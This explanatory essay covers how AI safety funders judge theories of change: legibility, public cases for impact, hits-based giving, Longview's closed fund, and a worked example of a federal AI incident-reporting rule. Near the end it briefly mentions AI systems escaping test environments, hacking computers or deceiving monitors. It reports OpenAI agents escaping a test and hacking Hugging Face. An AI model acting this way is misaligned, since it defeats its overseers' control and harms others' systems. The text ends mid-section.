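# Theories of change in AI safety funding: what a public case for impact requires and how funders assess it

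## What is a theory of change, and why do AI safety funders ask for one?

A theory of change is an organisation's explanation of how its activities will lead to the result it ultimately hopes to achieve. It sets out the causal steps from the organisation's current work to that result, and the assumptions behind each step. Charities, aid agencies and foundations have used theories of change since the 1990s to plan, evaluate and raise money for programmes.

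In AI safety, the field that works to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, the intended result is usually a lower chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Funders can't observe that chance directly or wait to see whether a catastrophe happens before deciding on the next grant. They therefore have to rely on a theory of change more than funders of schools or clinics do. Some of them call it a "theory of impact".

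### The parts of the chain

Suppose a charity runs an after-school reading club. Its activities are what its staff do, such as recruiting tutors, choosing books and holding sessions. Its outputs are what those activities directly produce, such as 120 sessions a year with 40 children at each. Outcomes are changes in the children, who begin to read at home and later score better on reading tests. The final impact is what the charity cares about for its own sake, such as fewer people in the town reaching adulthood unable to read a contract. Assumptions are whatever has to be true for one step to produce the next, for example that the children who most need help attend, that the tutors can teach, and that the test measures reading rather than practice at tests.

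People most often confuse outputs with outcomes. The club can hold all 120 sessions without improving the children's reading, just as a research group can publish ten papers on AI safety that no AI developer uses.

In *Theory of Change Basics*, Taplin and Clark (2012) say that every outcome needs an indicator, which is evidence that settles whether the outcome has happened. The indicator has to specify who will change, how many of them, by how much and by when. Taplin and Clark also draw a dashed line across the chain of outcomes, the "accountability ceiling". It separates the furthest outcome the group will answer for, such as stable employment for the people it trains, from the ultimate goal it hopes to serve but cannot achieve alone, such as an end to poverty in the neighbourhood. Most AI safety organisations would have to draw this line fairly low. A training programme can answer for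 how many of its graduates find work in the field, but it can hardly answer for whether the world avoids catastrophe, which is the outcome its funders want.

### Logic models and mission statements

Funders and charities often use "theory of change" and "logic model" interchangeably. *Theories of Change and Logic Models* (Clark and Anderson, 2004), written for professional evaluators, tries to distinguish them, noting that funders "almost all demand one or the other" and that the confusion hurts grantees. A logic model lists a programme's components under standard headings: inputs, activities, outputs, intermediate outcomes and long-term outcomes. For a reading club, it would list the club as an activity, attendance as an intermediate outcome and better scores as a long-term outcome. It would not explain why attendance should raise scores or how much attendance is enough. Clark and Anderson's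 theory of change for the club says that scores will rise only if pupils attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days and the teaching focuses on literacy and a love of reading. This claim is useful mainly because an evaluator could find it false.

A logic model usually starts with an existing programme, while Clark and Anderson recommend starting a theory of change with the goal and working backwards, asking at each stage what must already be in place. The order matters to a funder because an organisation that starts from its current work can nearly always find a series of steps connecting that work to a good outcome.

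A mission statement is even further from a theory of change. Waldron, Trusty and colleagues (2020), in *What Are Intended Impact and Theory of Change*, point out that missions are typically so broad that almost any mix of programmes would fit them. Their example is YW Boston, a charity with six programmes, a budget of under $3 million, and a mission "to eliminate racism, empower women" and promote peace, justice, freedom and dignity for all. When it worked out a theory of change, it settled on the narrower goal of getting more women of colour into leadership positions in Boston, which it would pursue by changing workplaces as well as training individuals. It then closed its health programme, its high-school leadership programme and its dialogues between young people and the police, all of which the mission would have justified keeping. "Reducing existential risk from AI" is a similarly broad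 mission.

### Where the idea comes from

The approach grew out of frustration with the evaluation of anti-poverty work in American cities. In the early 1990s private foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve schools, housing, health care and employment in one neighbourhood all at once. Evaluators struggled to tell whether these worked because the initiatives differed from place to place, changed many things at once, and could not be assigned to neighbourhoods at random. The Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, took up the problem, and Carol Weiss, a sociologist at Harvard, wrote a paper for it. Sharon Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association and once Weiss's student, calls the paper a classic.

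Weiss (1995), in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, observes that every social programme rests on a theory of why it will work, whether or not anyone has written it down. The evaluator's job is to set out that theory in fine detail and then test where it holds and where it fails. Her example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The basic theory is that they lack skills and work habits, so the scheme should teach them both. Weiss breaks this into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear about the training, sign up, attend, learn and absorb the lessons. They then have to look for work, jobs with adequate pay have to exist in the trades taught, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay. Weiss doesn't calculate the odds, but if each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time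 in five.

She uses the list to explain a disappointing record. The best job-training programmes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. In a San Diego scheme that policymakers hailed as a great success, about 6 per cent more of the participants than of a comparison group were in work after two years, and part of that gap had faded by the fifth year. She then applies the method to the community initiatives themselves. One of the first assumptions she identifies is that around half a million dollars per community per year would make a significant difference, even though the federal War on Poverty had spent far more.

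Weiss acknowledged that people may state a theory so loosely that no evidence could count against it, and that making their assumptions public carries political risk. It invites attack from people who dispute the reasoning and from people who feel slighted by it.

Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, reported on early attempts to use the method. They proposed that a good theory of change should be plausible (evidence and common sense suggest that the steps would follow), doable (the money, people and institutions needed to carry it out exist) and testable (an evaluator could track its progress). They found that participants easily agreed on the distant goal and described their first activities, but when asked what they would be doing in the fifth year, they tended to answer, "Ask us in the fourth year,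 and we'll tell you." The steps in between were the hardest to specify because little was known about how early results lead to later ones.

The method's later record is mixed. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six published evaluations of this kind and found that it was not always clear how the data bore on the theory, although the approach did identify some unnecessary programme components. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that programme theories had become common and were often used simplistically. A diagram of boxes and arrows may therefore not explain to a funder how a project would achieve its goals.

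### Who funds AI safety, and with how much

A small number of institutions make most of the philanthropic grants in the field.

- Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest by a wide margin. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.
- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and runs its own AI programme. Its public fund looks for cases that a wide range of donors can follow.
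- The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary recommenders to divide money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year round, many of them from individuals and small projects, and covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.
- The AI Risk Mitigation Fund makes similar grants but confines itself to AI.
- Manifund runs a website on which applicants post their proposals for anyone to read and fund. Its listings for technical AI safety have ranged from research projects and career advice to a series of videos warning the public about extinction.

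The sums have grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing new people and institutions into the field), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

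Few people decide where this money goes. Grantmakers find, investigate and recommend grants, usually with other people's money. By a rough estimate from March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide do this full-time for AI safety. Divided evenly among them, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be between $17 million and $33 million each.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Anthropic also matches gifts of equity by its 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or give most of their shares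 until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimates roughly $40 billion, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this figure depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing.

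These projections cover giving to all causes, and global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same donors. Some critics doubt that groups funded by AI fortunes can scrutinise AI companies freely. Still, even a small share of $37 billion would exceed what AI safety now receives, and most of it would come from people who have never assessed a grant.

### Why funders ask

A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria can compare the number of cases in villages that received nets with the number in villages that did not, and within a year or two it has a fair idea of whether the nets work. The funder does not need to be persuaded by the charity's explanation, because it will see from the case counts if the explanation is wrong.

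An averted catastrophe leaves nothing to count. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10 per cent, and that a project, if it works, brings this down to 9.99 per cent. For a single project that would be an enormous achievement. Now suppose the period passes safely. A safe outcome had a 90.01 per cent chance if the project worked and a 90 per cent chance if it did nothing, so seeing it should raise a funder's odds that the project worked by about one part in nine thousand. A project that cut the risk by a full percentage point would fare little better: the odds would rise by about 1 per cent. And the evidence, such as it is, arrives once, after all the grants are spent. (A catastrophe would be equally uninformative about any particular project, and nobody might be left to draw the lesson.)

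A company with a bad product loses customers, but a charity that achieves nothing can carry on for years as long as its donors believe in it, because the people who pay for its work are seldom the people it serves. AI safety is an extreme case because its beneficiaries are everyone alive, and they cannot tell whether they have benefited.

Donors in this position rely on other people's judgment. An engineer with newly valuable shares gives to a fund, the fund relies on a grantmaker, and the grantmaker relies in part on what other researchers say about the applicant. A written theory of change does not remove the need for trust, but it gives outsiders something to check. The engineer may have no view on whether a research group is any good, yet know from experience whether an AI company would ever adopt the technique the group is developing. If the whole case depends on that step, one person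 with relevant experience can find the flaw. That person needs a legible case, which a reader without inside knowledge can follow step by step. The case must also be public, so that anyone can check it and not only the funder.

The funder can also use the chain to check progress in the meantime. For example, a group that builds tests for dangerous abilities in AI models might have the theory that it will build a reliable test, AI companies will run it before they release a model, a bad result will lead a company to delay the release or add safeguards, and fewer dangerous models will reach the public. A funder can see within a year whether the test exists and within two or three whether companies use it. If none do, the funder knows which link has failed and can ask whether the remedy is a better test, a regulation that requires one, or a different project.

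Intermediate results can show that a theory of change has failed, but they are much weaker evidence that it has succeeded. An intermediate result can stand in for the final one when research has established that the first leads to the second. In one of Weiss's examples, evaluators of programmes that help people stop smoking measure only how many people stop, because medical research has already shown that stopping prevents lung disease. Nobody has established the equivalent link in AI safety. Whether wider use of such tests lowers the risk of catastrophe, and by how much, is disputed, so a project can meet every milestone and still have contributed nothing. Milestones can also skew what a group works on. Weiss noted the worry that community initiatives would work on whatever the evaluators measured, as teachers teach to the test, and a safety group that has promised its funder a number of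 papers faces the same temptation.

### Counterfactual and marginal impact

Even if every step in a theory of change holds, it can overstate a grant's impact. The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The San Diego evaluators could estimate this because they had a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared when they compared the two groups' employment rates. Connell and Kubisch accepted that a theory of change is weaker evidence than a randomised trial and recommended it for cases where a trial is impossible. AI safety is one of those cases because there is only one world to observe.

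The remaining option is to reason about what would have happened otherwise at each link: whether the trainee would have entered the field anyway, whether the company would have built its own test, and whether another funder would have paid. The last question is easy to get wrong. If a second funder would certainly have covered the project, the first funder's grant freed the second funder's money, and its effect is whatever that money was then used for rather than the project itself.

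Marginal impact is what the next dollar achieves, as opposed to the average dollar so far. Imagine a training programme that has spent $1 million and produced 20 researchers, an average of $50,000 each. It asks for another $500,000. The strongest applicants already have places, so the extra money will produce five more researchers, at $100,000 each. If two of those five would have entered the field anyway, the grant adds three, at about $167,000 each. All three figures are correct, and an organisation's website will usually give the first. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it looks at how a grantee could use additional funding, and not only at how cost-effective the existing work has been. A theory of change written for a funder should therefore describe what the new money will do.

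### The objection from hits-based giving

Not everyone agrees that a funder should ask for a strong case in advance. The best-known dissent is *Hits-based Giving* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. It argues that philanthropy resembles venture capital, where an investor backs many companies, loses money on most and earns it all back on a few. One of the historical successes it cites is the contraceptive pill. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy donor, paid for much of the early research when few institutions would support it.

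Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each with a one-in-ten chance of producing benefits worth $50 million and otherwise producing nothing. The expected return is $50 million on an outlay of $10 million. Yet at least nine of the ten grants will probably fail, and there is about a 35 per cent chance that all ten will. A funder who required each grant to be likely to succeed would reject all ten, despite their high expected return.

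Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy would not require a strong evidence base, a high probability of success or the agreement of experts before funding something, and that its staff should not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He worried that a grantmaker who was imagining the public write-up would avoid good projects whose merits were complex and hard to summarise. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund takes a similar view of risk, and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely but that could influence national policy.

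The comparison with venture capital is limited because a funder of AI safety may never learn which of its grants succeeded. A venture investor eventually finds out which companies made money, and can drop a partner who keeps choosing badly. "Most of these will fail" could describe either an excellent portfolio of safety grants or a worthless one, so the funder has even more reason to write down beforehand what success would look like.

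A theory of change has to set out what would need to happen for a project to succeed, but it doesn't have to claim that success is likely. In *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, a guide written for the Aspen Institute, Anderson asks groups to acknowledge where they have gaps in their knowledge and where they are taking "leaps of faith". MATS, now one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers, is an example of a project that began with little evidence. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford initiative, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows. It had almost no track record, but anyone could have stated its theory of change, which was that the field was short of researchers and a summer of preparation might turn capable software engineers into researchers. Requiring a theory of change would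 not have ruled the project out, though requiring evidence that it would work might well have.

This answers the complaint about uncertainty better than the complaint about writing. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The chain of causes is again easy to state, but much of the case must rest on a judgement of one person's standing and ability. A grantmaker can judge these soundly without being able to explain every reason. A funder who counted only what applicants could put on paper would favour those who write well. It is probably more sensible to list the judgement among the assumptions, so that a sceptical donor can at least see how much depends on it.

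## What makes a case for impact legible and public?

The clearest statement of the requirement comes from the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which Longview Philanthropy ran from 2022 to 2026. Anyone could donate, and Longview's grantmakers divided the money among organisations working on risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. According to Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), every grantee had to have a "compelling, transparent, and public case" for how its activities would have an impact, and one that appealed to a wide range of donors. Longview called this having a legible theory of change.

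### How the wording changed

The fund opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, a joint project with Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and Kit (2022) expected longtermism to become much more popular and wanted to give newcomers somewhere to donate. They recommended that donors who already knew the field well give to the existing Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals. Its managers had chosen not to require that the public be able to follow their decisions. The new fund would favour larger organisations whose work took less background to understand.

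By late 2024, the requirement had new wording on the fund's donation page (Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*) and in Longview Philanthropy's own appeal for donations. Longview changed it again in November 2025.

| Version | What the case had to show | Which donors it had to reach | Did it have to be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, launch | Cost-effectiveness | "Most donors interested in longtermism" would understand it | Not stated |
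| Late 2024, donation page | Impact | Most of the fund's donors would "understand and appreciate" it | Not stated |
| December 2024, appeal | Impact | "A range of donors" would appreciate it | Not stated |
| November 2025, appeal | How the activities would have an impact | It would appeal to "a wide range of donors" | Yes |

The word "public" appears only in the last version. In 2022 the fund was responsible for publishing the reasons for its grants, and Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can told a commenter that it would issue reports explaining each one. By 2025 the grantee needed to have a public case. Taken literally, this requirement ruled out a project with an excellent case for impact if only a funder could see that case.

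Two smaller changes in wording loosened the standard. The first replaced cost-effectiveness with impact, so a case no longer needed an estimate of how much good a given sum buys, only a claim that some good will follow. The second replaced understanding with appeal, and a case can appeal to donors who don't understand it well enough to reject it. Longview may have meant nothing by either change, since these were short appeals for money and Giving What We Can kept the word "understand" in a later version of its page. But a funder that wants outsiders to check its grantees' reasoning should ask for cases that outsiders can understand, whether or not they find them appealing.

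### Persuasive, open, published and understandable

Longview's sentence contains four demands, and a project can easily meet some and fail others.

Suppose a group that briefs legislators about AI says on its website that it gives lawmakers the facts they need to write good laws. Most people who read this will understand it, and many will like it, but it gives no reason to believe that a briefing has ever changed a law.

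In a 40-page memo for its largest funder, the same group names the legislators, lists five amendments they altered after a briefing, and admits that two of the five would probably have turned out the same without the briefing. The case is persuasive and candid, but the group can't publish it without embarrassing the legislators and losing their trust. It could publish a version without the names and amendments. Readers could then follow the argument and see that it depends entirely on the amendments, but they would have to take the group's word for them.

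Publishing everything doesn't guarantee that donors will understand it. A team looking for mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems might post every proof online and still leave nearly all donors unable to judge whether the work is making progress. A case can also be open, published and easy to understand without persuading anyone. If a first-time applicant states plainly that the idea has a one-in-fifty chance of working and that nobody on the team has done anything similar, many donors would appreciate the honesty but fund someone else.

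### Why a grantee might need many donors

Longview's second test for the fund was whether a project would benefit from having many donors. In 2022 a grantee could qualify by passing either this test or the one about its case for impact. By late 2025 every grantee needed a public case, and Longview said that grantees often but not always passed the second test.

The main reason for the test is independence. A group that advises governments on regulating AI companies is easy to dismiss if one billionaire funds it, and even easier to dismiss if the money comes from an AI company's shareholders. Two thousand small donors are harder to portray as an interest group. The two tests are also related, because an organisation is unlikely to attract thousands of donors with a case that only specialists can follow.

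A pooled fund can provide only limited independence. The donors supplied the money, but a few Longview grantmakers decided where it went. An organisation that received $150,000 from the fund and $3 million from a single foundation would still depend on the foundation.

Longview modelled its grantmaking on a set of grants from 2024, when it gave $733,000, more than half of the fund's allocation, to six civil society organisations invited to help draft the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. The Code sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can meet their legal duties. Longview argued that the value of giving expert advice to the drafters was easy to see, that the groups had to be credibly independent of any single interest, and that they needed the money quickly.

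This case is easier to follow than most in AI safety. In it, the groups use the money to take part in the drafting, their advice makes the Code stronger, and companies that sign it take more precautions. A reader could compare successive drafts to see whether the text became stricter, but it would be much harder to tell whether these six groups caused the change, because many other participants were also sending comments. A donor could judge the early steps, but the later ones remained about as uncertain as they are for any policy group.

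The fund's other grants in 2024 were smaller and included $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and $50,000, possibly shared with Longview's partners, for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Technical research could also pass the test. In 2023 the fund gave $100,000 to FAR.AI, a research group that found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI systems, and contributed to a $220,000 grant for automated tests of AI models.

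In 2025 the fund made six grants from $1.5 million given by 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 per donor. The policy grantees worked on AI governance in the United States and Europe, trained people for government jobs, and arranged discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Others studied what AI systems can do, whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and how rapid progress might affect society.

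Longview closed the fund in 2026. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the final round would include donations that arrived by 30 September, and the fund had by then granted more than $3.5 million. Longview explained that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, while its comparative advantage is advising major donors. It pointed donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth and which had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

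The decision is easy to understand. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 through all its funds and advice, and the public fund's $1.5 million was about 3 per cent of that. Explaining a grant to 2,171 people who give $690 each takes at least as much work as explaining it to one person who gives $1.5 million, and probably more. Longview did not say that the demand for public cases was the burden, and covering three different risks may have mattered just as much. No fund now applies the clearest published test for a public case, a few months before many Anthropic employees will be able to sell or give away their shares, though the richest of them can get Longview's advice in private.

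### How to write such a case

Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for analysts at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, is the most useful guide for an applicant. He starts from the question readers bring to any analysis, which is how much it should change their minds. To answer it, they need to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts the author took, how sure the author is of each claim, and what would change the author's mind.

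Muehlhauser first recommends opening with a summary of the main conclusions, each linked to the section that supports it. Second, he recommends making clear which considerations matter most. He criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not showing readers that randomised trials had influenced his conclusion most. Third, he recommends stating how confident the author is in each major claim and what kind of support it has.

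Writers can express confidence with a word such as "likely" or, where the claim matters enough, a probability. Their support for a claim can range from careful study of research they are qualified to assess, to a quick skim of research they are not qualified to assess, to a vague impression from conversations. Muehlhauser does not object to vague impressions as long as the reader can recognise them as such. In one report he estimated that developing a better way of measuring sleep would cost between $2 million and $20 million, then added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

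Suppose a fellowship that places engineers in government writes, "Our fellows bring technical expertise to policymaking, leading to better AI policy." Rewritten along Muehlhauser's lines, it might read:

> Thirty fellows took government posts last year, according to our records. We guess that half of them would not have done so without us, based on a survey of the fellows, who have reason to answer in our favour. We think technical staff improve policy mainly by catching mistakes in draft rules. Our whole argument depends on this claim, and we are about 60 per cent confident in it. We know of three cases and can describe two.

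The second version is longer and less attractive, but it shows a sceptical donor what to check. They can ask about the two cases, or ask someone who works in government whether engineers catch such mistakes.

Full documentation of this kind takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser's extreme example is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes and gives a source or an indication of the reasoning for nearly every substantive claim. He thinks this isn't worth the effort for most analysts. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* similarly argues that full documentation makes less sense for Open Philanthropy than for GiveWell, because GiveWell exists mainly to advise the public and Open Philanthropy does not. Muehlhauser also accepts that an author sometimes can't share the reasons for a view, and recommends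 simply saying so.

The method is harder for applicants to use than for analysts. Muehlhauser was writing mainly for people whose pay does not depend on reaching a particular conclusion. A charity that admits to being 60 per cent confident competes for the same money as charities that leave the number out, and a donor cannot quickly tell whether the 60 per cent is honest. Applicants will write this way only if funders visibly reward it, or at least stop punishing it.

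### What donors see in private

Some work cannot make a public case for its impact, however well its leaders write. Longview Philanthropy offers people who give more than $100,000 access to private funds, and sends the funds' reports only to those donors. It says this allows it to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, one of these private funds supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025. Longview's public fund made a third as many grants in all of 2025.

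Only one of Longview's three reasons, confidentiality, strictly requires privacy. A funder could publish the case for a grant that will probably fail, and say so. A private case can still be thorough. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* says that the organisation's written recommendations to philanthropists include the best case against each grant, which few charities would put on a donation page. A major donor may therefore see a more open case than the public does.

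Outsiders can't check the claims made for private giving. *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors giving >$100k / year* (Sim, zdgroff and colleagues, 2025) argued that gaps in funding can make a new donor's gift several times more valuable than money from existing donors. That may well be right, but Longview shares the recommendations that would help to show it only with donors giving more than $100,000 a year. Even for the public fund, Townsend (2023) could not publish the details of individual grants in *Evaluation report*, and told readers that they would have to trust his judgement to a significant extent.

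A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker went further in 2026, writing that many of the most impressive successes they knew of were too sensitive to describe. They gave a few well-known examples and asked readers to trust them about the rest. If this is true, the public record makes AI safety funding look less effective than it has been. But a grantmaker with few successes could make the same claim, and the essay aimed to persuade people to become grantmakers. As a partial remedy, the writer suggested that anyone seriously considering the career ask grantmakers directly for more evidence. A sceptical donor could do the same. Outsiders who had seen the evidence in confidence would provide some check on the claim, especially if some of them had no stake in the answer.

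An exchange under Longview's 2025 appeal shows how a few paragraphs in public can clarify a disagreement. A commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not Longview's private Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences and how people should treat them if so. The commenter expected the fund to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused recruitment. The fund's manager replied by ranking its goals and giving a rough breakdown of the money, with about half going to field-building and 40 per cent to research. The critic was "somewhat glad to hear this" and narrowed the objection to one main point, that broad recruitment brings in people who will work on the wrong questions. The fund's private reports might never have reached this critic.

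### Does the demand for legibility keep money from the best work?

On the day the Longtermism Fund launched, the researcher Nuño Sempere asked whether the best opportunities would meet its bar for legibility. He suspected they would not.

The replies did not really dispute this. Linch, a commenter, said the drawback was smaller than it looked, because a skilled grantmaker who found a great but illegible project could pass it to another funder. Caleb, who worked at EA Funds, the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund, said such projects already had good options in that fund and a programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Townsend thought some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants might be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund. But he pointed out that much good work was legible enough to support, and that the two kinds of funder could divide the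 field.

This division of labour makes sense because a legible fund can increase the money available for illegible work. Townsend and his co-authors expected large funders to respond to many of the fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. A small donor's $1,000 for a well-understood think tank could then free $1,000 of a large funder's money for an obscure research project. But this depends on the other funders continuing to give. FTX went bankrupt three months after Caleb's comment, and its grant programme ended.

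By 2026 the complaint had spread from one fund to the whole field. Dan Braun, who studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He mainly meant the ambition to solve fundamental problems and so bring about a step change in people's ability to control AI. He explained in the comments that ambitious proposals are very hard to assess because they usually lack good short-term milestones, and that the people who make them often have no legible experience.

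Another commenter described the bottleneck more precisely, arguing that only a few dozen people are equipped to evaluate an ambitious proposal seriously, and that they tend to have strong opinions and favourite directions of their own. The commenter was 80 per cent confident of this, but had never been present for a decision about such a project. A post called *What's the deal with evals* speculates that funders like to pay for evaluations of AI models because they can point to a finished product afterwards, while theoretical research may produce nothing tangible. The post admits that this is a guess about funders' motives, but it would explain why legible work attracts money even from funders who do not formally require legibility.

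Some commenters disagreed with Braun. One accepted that jobs at AI companies pull people towards whatever is currently useful to those companies, but doubted that funding had the same effect, and could not think of an ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement than it was getting. Another thought that ambitious projects could find funding but had to meet a higher standard, and that this seemed reasonable. A third said that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting questions they don't yet know how to scale up.

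A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving gave the only figure in the discussion, saying they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for one kind of ambitious work. These grants went to technical researchers who wanted to reduce the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, knew the field's literature well, and were using mathematical methods to get stronger safety guarantees. The grantmaker did not think this settled the argument and said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

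Illegible research is getting tens of millions of dollars, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends on everything, which rules out the strongest version of the complaint. But that is only about a ninth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, and 4 per cent of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026. Nobody in the exchange had the data that would show a bias, which would have to cover the proposals that funders turned down and those that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. Braun himself said that all the directions he had in mind already had some funding, and that he was not claiming that grantmakers could easily fix the problem.

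### Problems that are hard to explain

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, makes a more radical argument than Braun in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Braun wanted researchers to take on more fundamental problems, while Wei Dai is concerned with whether the people who decide to release an AI system can understand a problem at all.

Wei Dai argues that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, because it brings release forward and leaves less time for the problems that decision-makers can't see. Suppose a company's board knows that its new model will help people build weapons and refuses to release it until someone fixes this. The model has a second flaw, which could do as much harm but which the board does not understand. If a safety researcher fixes the first flaw, the board sees no remaining problem and releases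 the model with the second flaw intact. Making the second flaw legible to the board would be almost as good as fixing it. Wei Dai adds that problems obscure to company leaders and policymakers are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who will therefore neglect them.

The most common objection was that company leaders do not behave like this board. Commenters noted that companies already release models despite visible, unsolved safety problems. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders ignore the problems they understand, fixing those problems does not speed up release, and the work is worth doing for its own sake. Wei Dai also raised an objection to his own argument, which he attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that work on legible problems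 can help solve later ones. Learning to make today's models follow instructions, for example, may teach researchers what they need to know to control much more capable models.

These objections address whether legible work does harm, but not the claim that matters most to a funder, that illegible problems are neglected. That claim is plausible, but Wei Dai infers it without evidence about grants. A neglected problem also isn't necessarily worth funding. A problem may be hard to explain because it is deep or because the person explaining it is confused, and a funder who can't follow the explanation will struggle to tell which.

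He ran into this difficulty with his own post. It gave no example of an illegible problem, and several readers asked for one, so he wrote *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* partly in response. The list includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people are going to rely on them for safety research. Most donors would not have thought of the second problem, and many would find it strange, yet it takes only a few sentences to explain. If AI systems do much of the research on how to make AI safe, they will face questions about what people ought to want, and they won't be able to use experiments to find out when they have gone wrong.

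A plan can be easy to explain even when the problem it addresses is not. For example, a group worried about philosophical competence could propose to write a clear account of the problem, brief the safety teams at five AI companies, and check a year later how many of the people it briefed can describe the problem accurately and whether any are working on it. A donor who had never heard of the problem could follow that plan and check whether it succeeded, but the group would need to devote most of its public case to why the problem is real.

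Mathematical work on safety guarantees tends to have the opposite difficulty. Almost anyone can understand why a proof that a powerful AI system will not deceive its makers would be good, but very few people can judge whether a particular line of research will lead to one. More explanation for the general reader won't help much, because the doubtful step is technical. A donor needs to know who has assessed that step, what they concluded, and whether any of them would have preferred the money to go to their own line of work. Reviewers may be easier to find than funders assume. Braun says that leading researchers in his field, interpretability, receive far fewer requests to review funding proposals than they could handle.

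## What does a complete case look like, worked through with numbers?

Suppose a policy institute in Washington asks for $2 million a year to draft a federal rule on reporting AI incidents and persuade Congress to adopt it. The institute and its probabilities are invented, but the evidence for and against each step is real.

The rule would make companies that develop the most capable AI models tell a government office when a model escapes its test environment, breaks into someone else's computers or deceives the people monitoring it. It would cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and would apply during training and internal testing. The office would investigate the worst cases and pass the lessons to other companies. The institute hopes to prevent a catastrophe in which, within ten years, an AI system escapes its developer's control and does harm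 on a global scale.

The institute makes four claims. Its work raises the chance that Congress adopts the rule from 5 to 20 per cent. If Congress does, there is a 50 per cent chance that companies comply in substance. If they comply, their reports have a 10 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Without the rule, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 per cent.

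### The evidence for each step

State laws show that a rule of this kind can pass and spread. California enacted one, SB 53, in 2025, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Such rules are scarce elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and 78 places where it looked for one and found none. This scarcity fits a low starting figure such as 5 per cent, but it does not support the other 15 points, which rest on the institute's own opinion of its work.

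The main doubt about adoption is that events may matter more than drafting. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If Congress acts, it may be because of the hack rather than the drafting.

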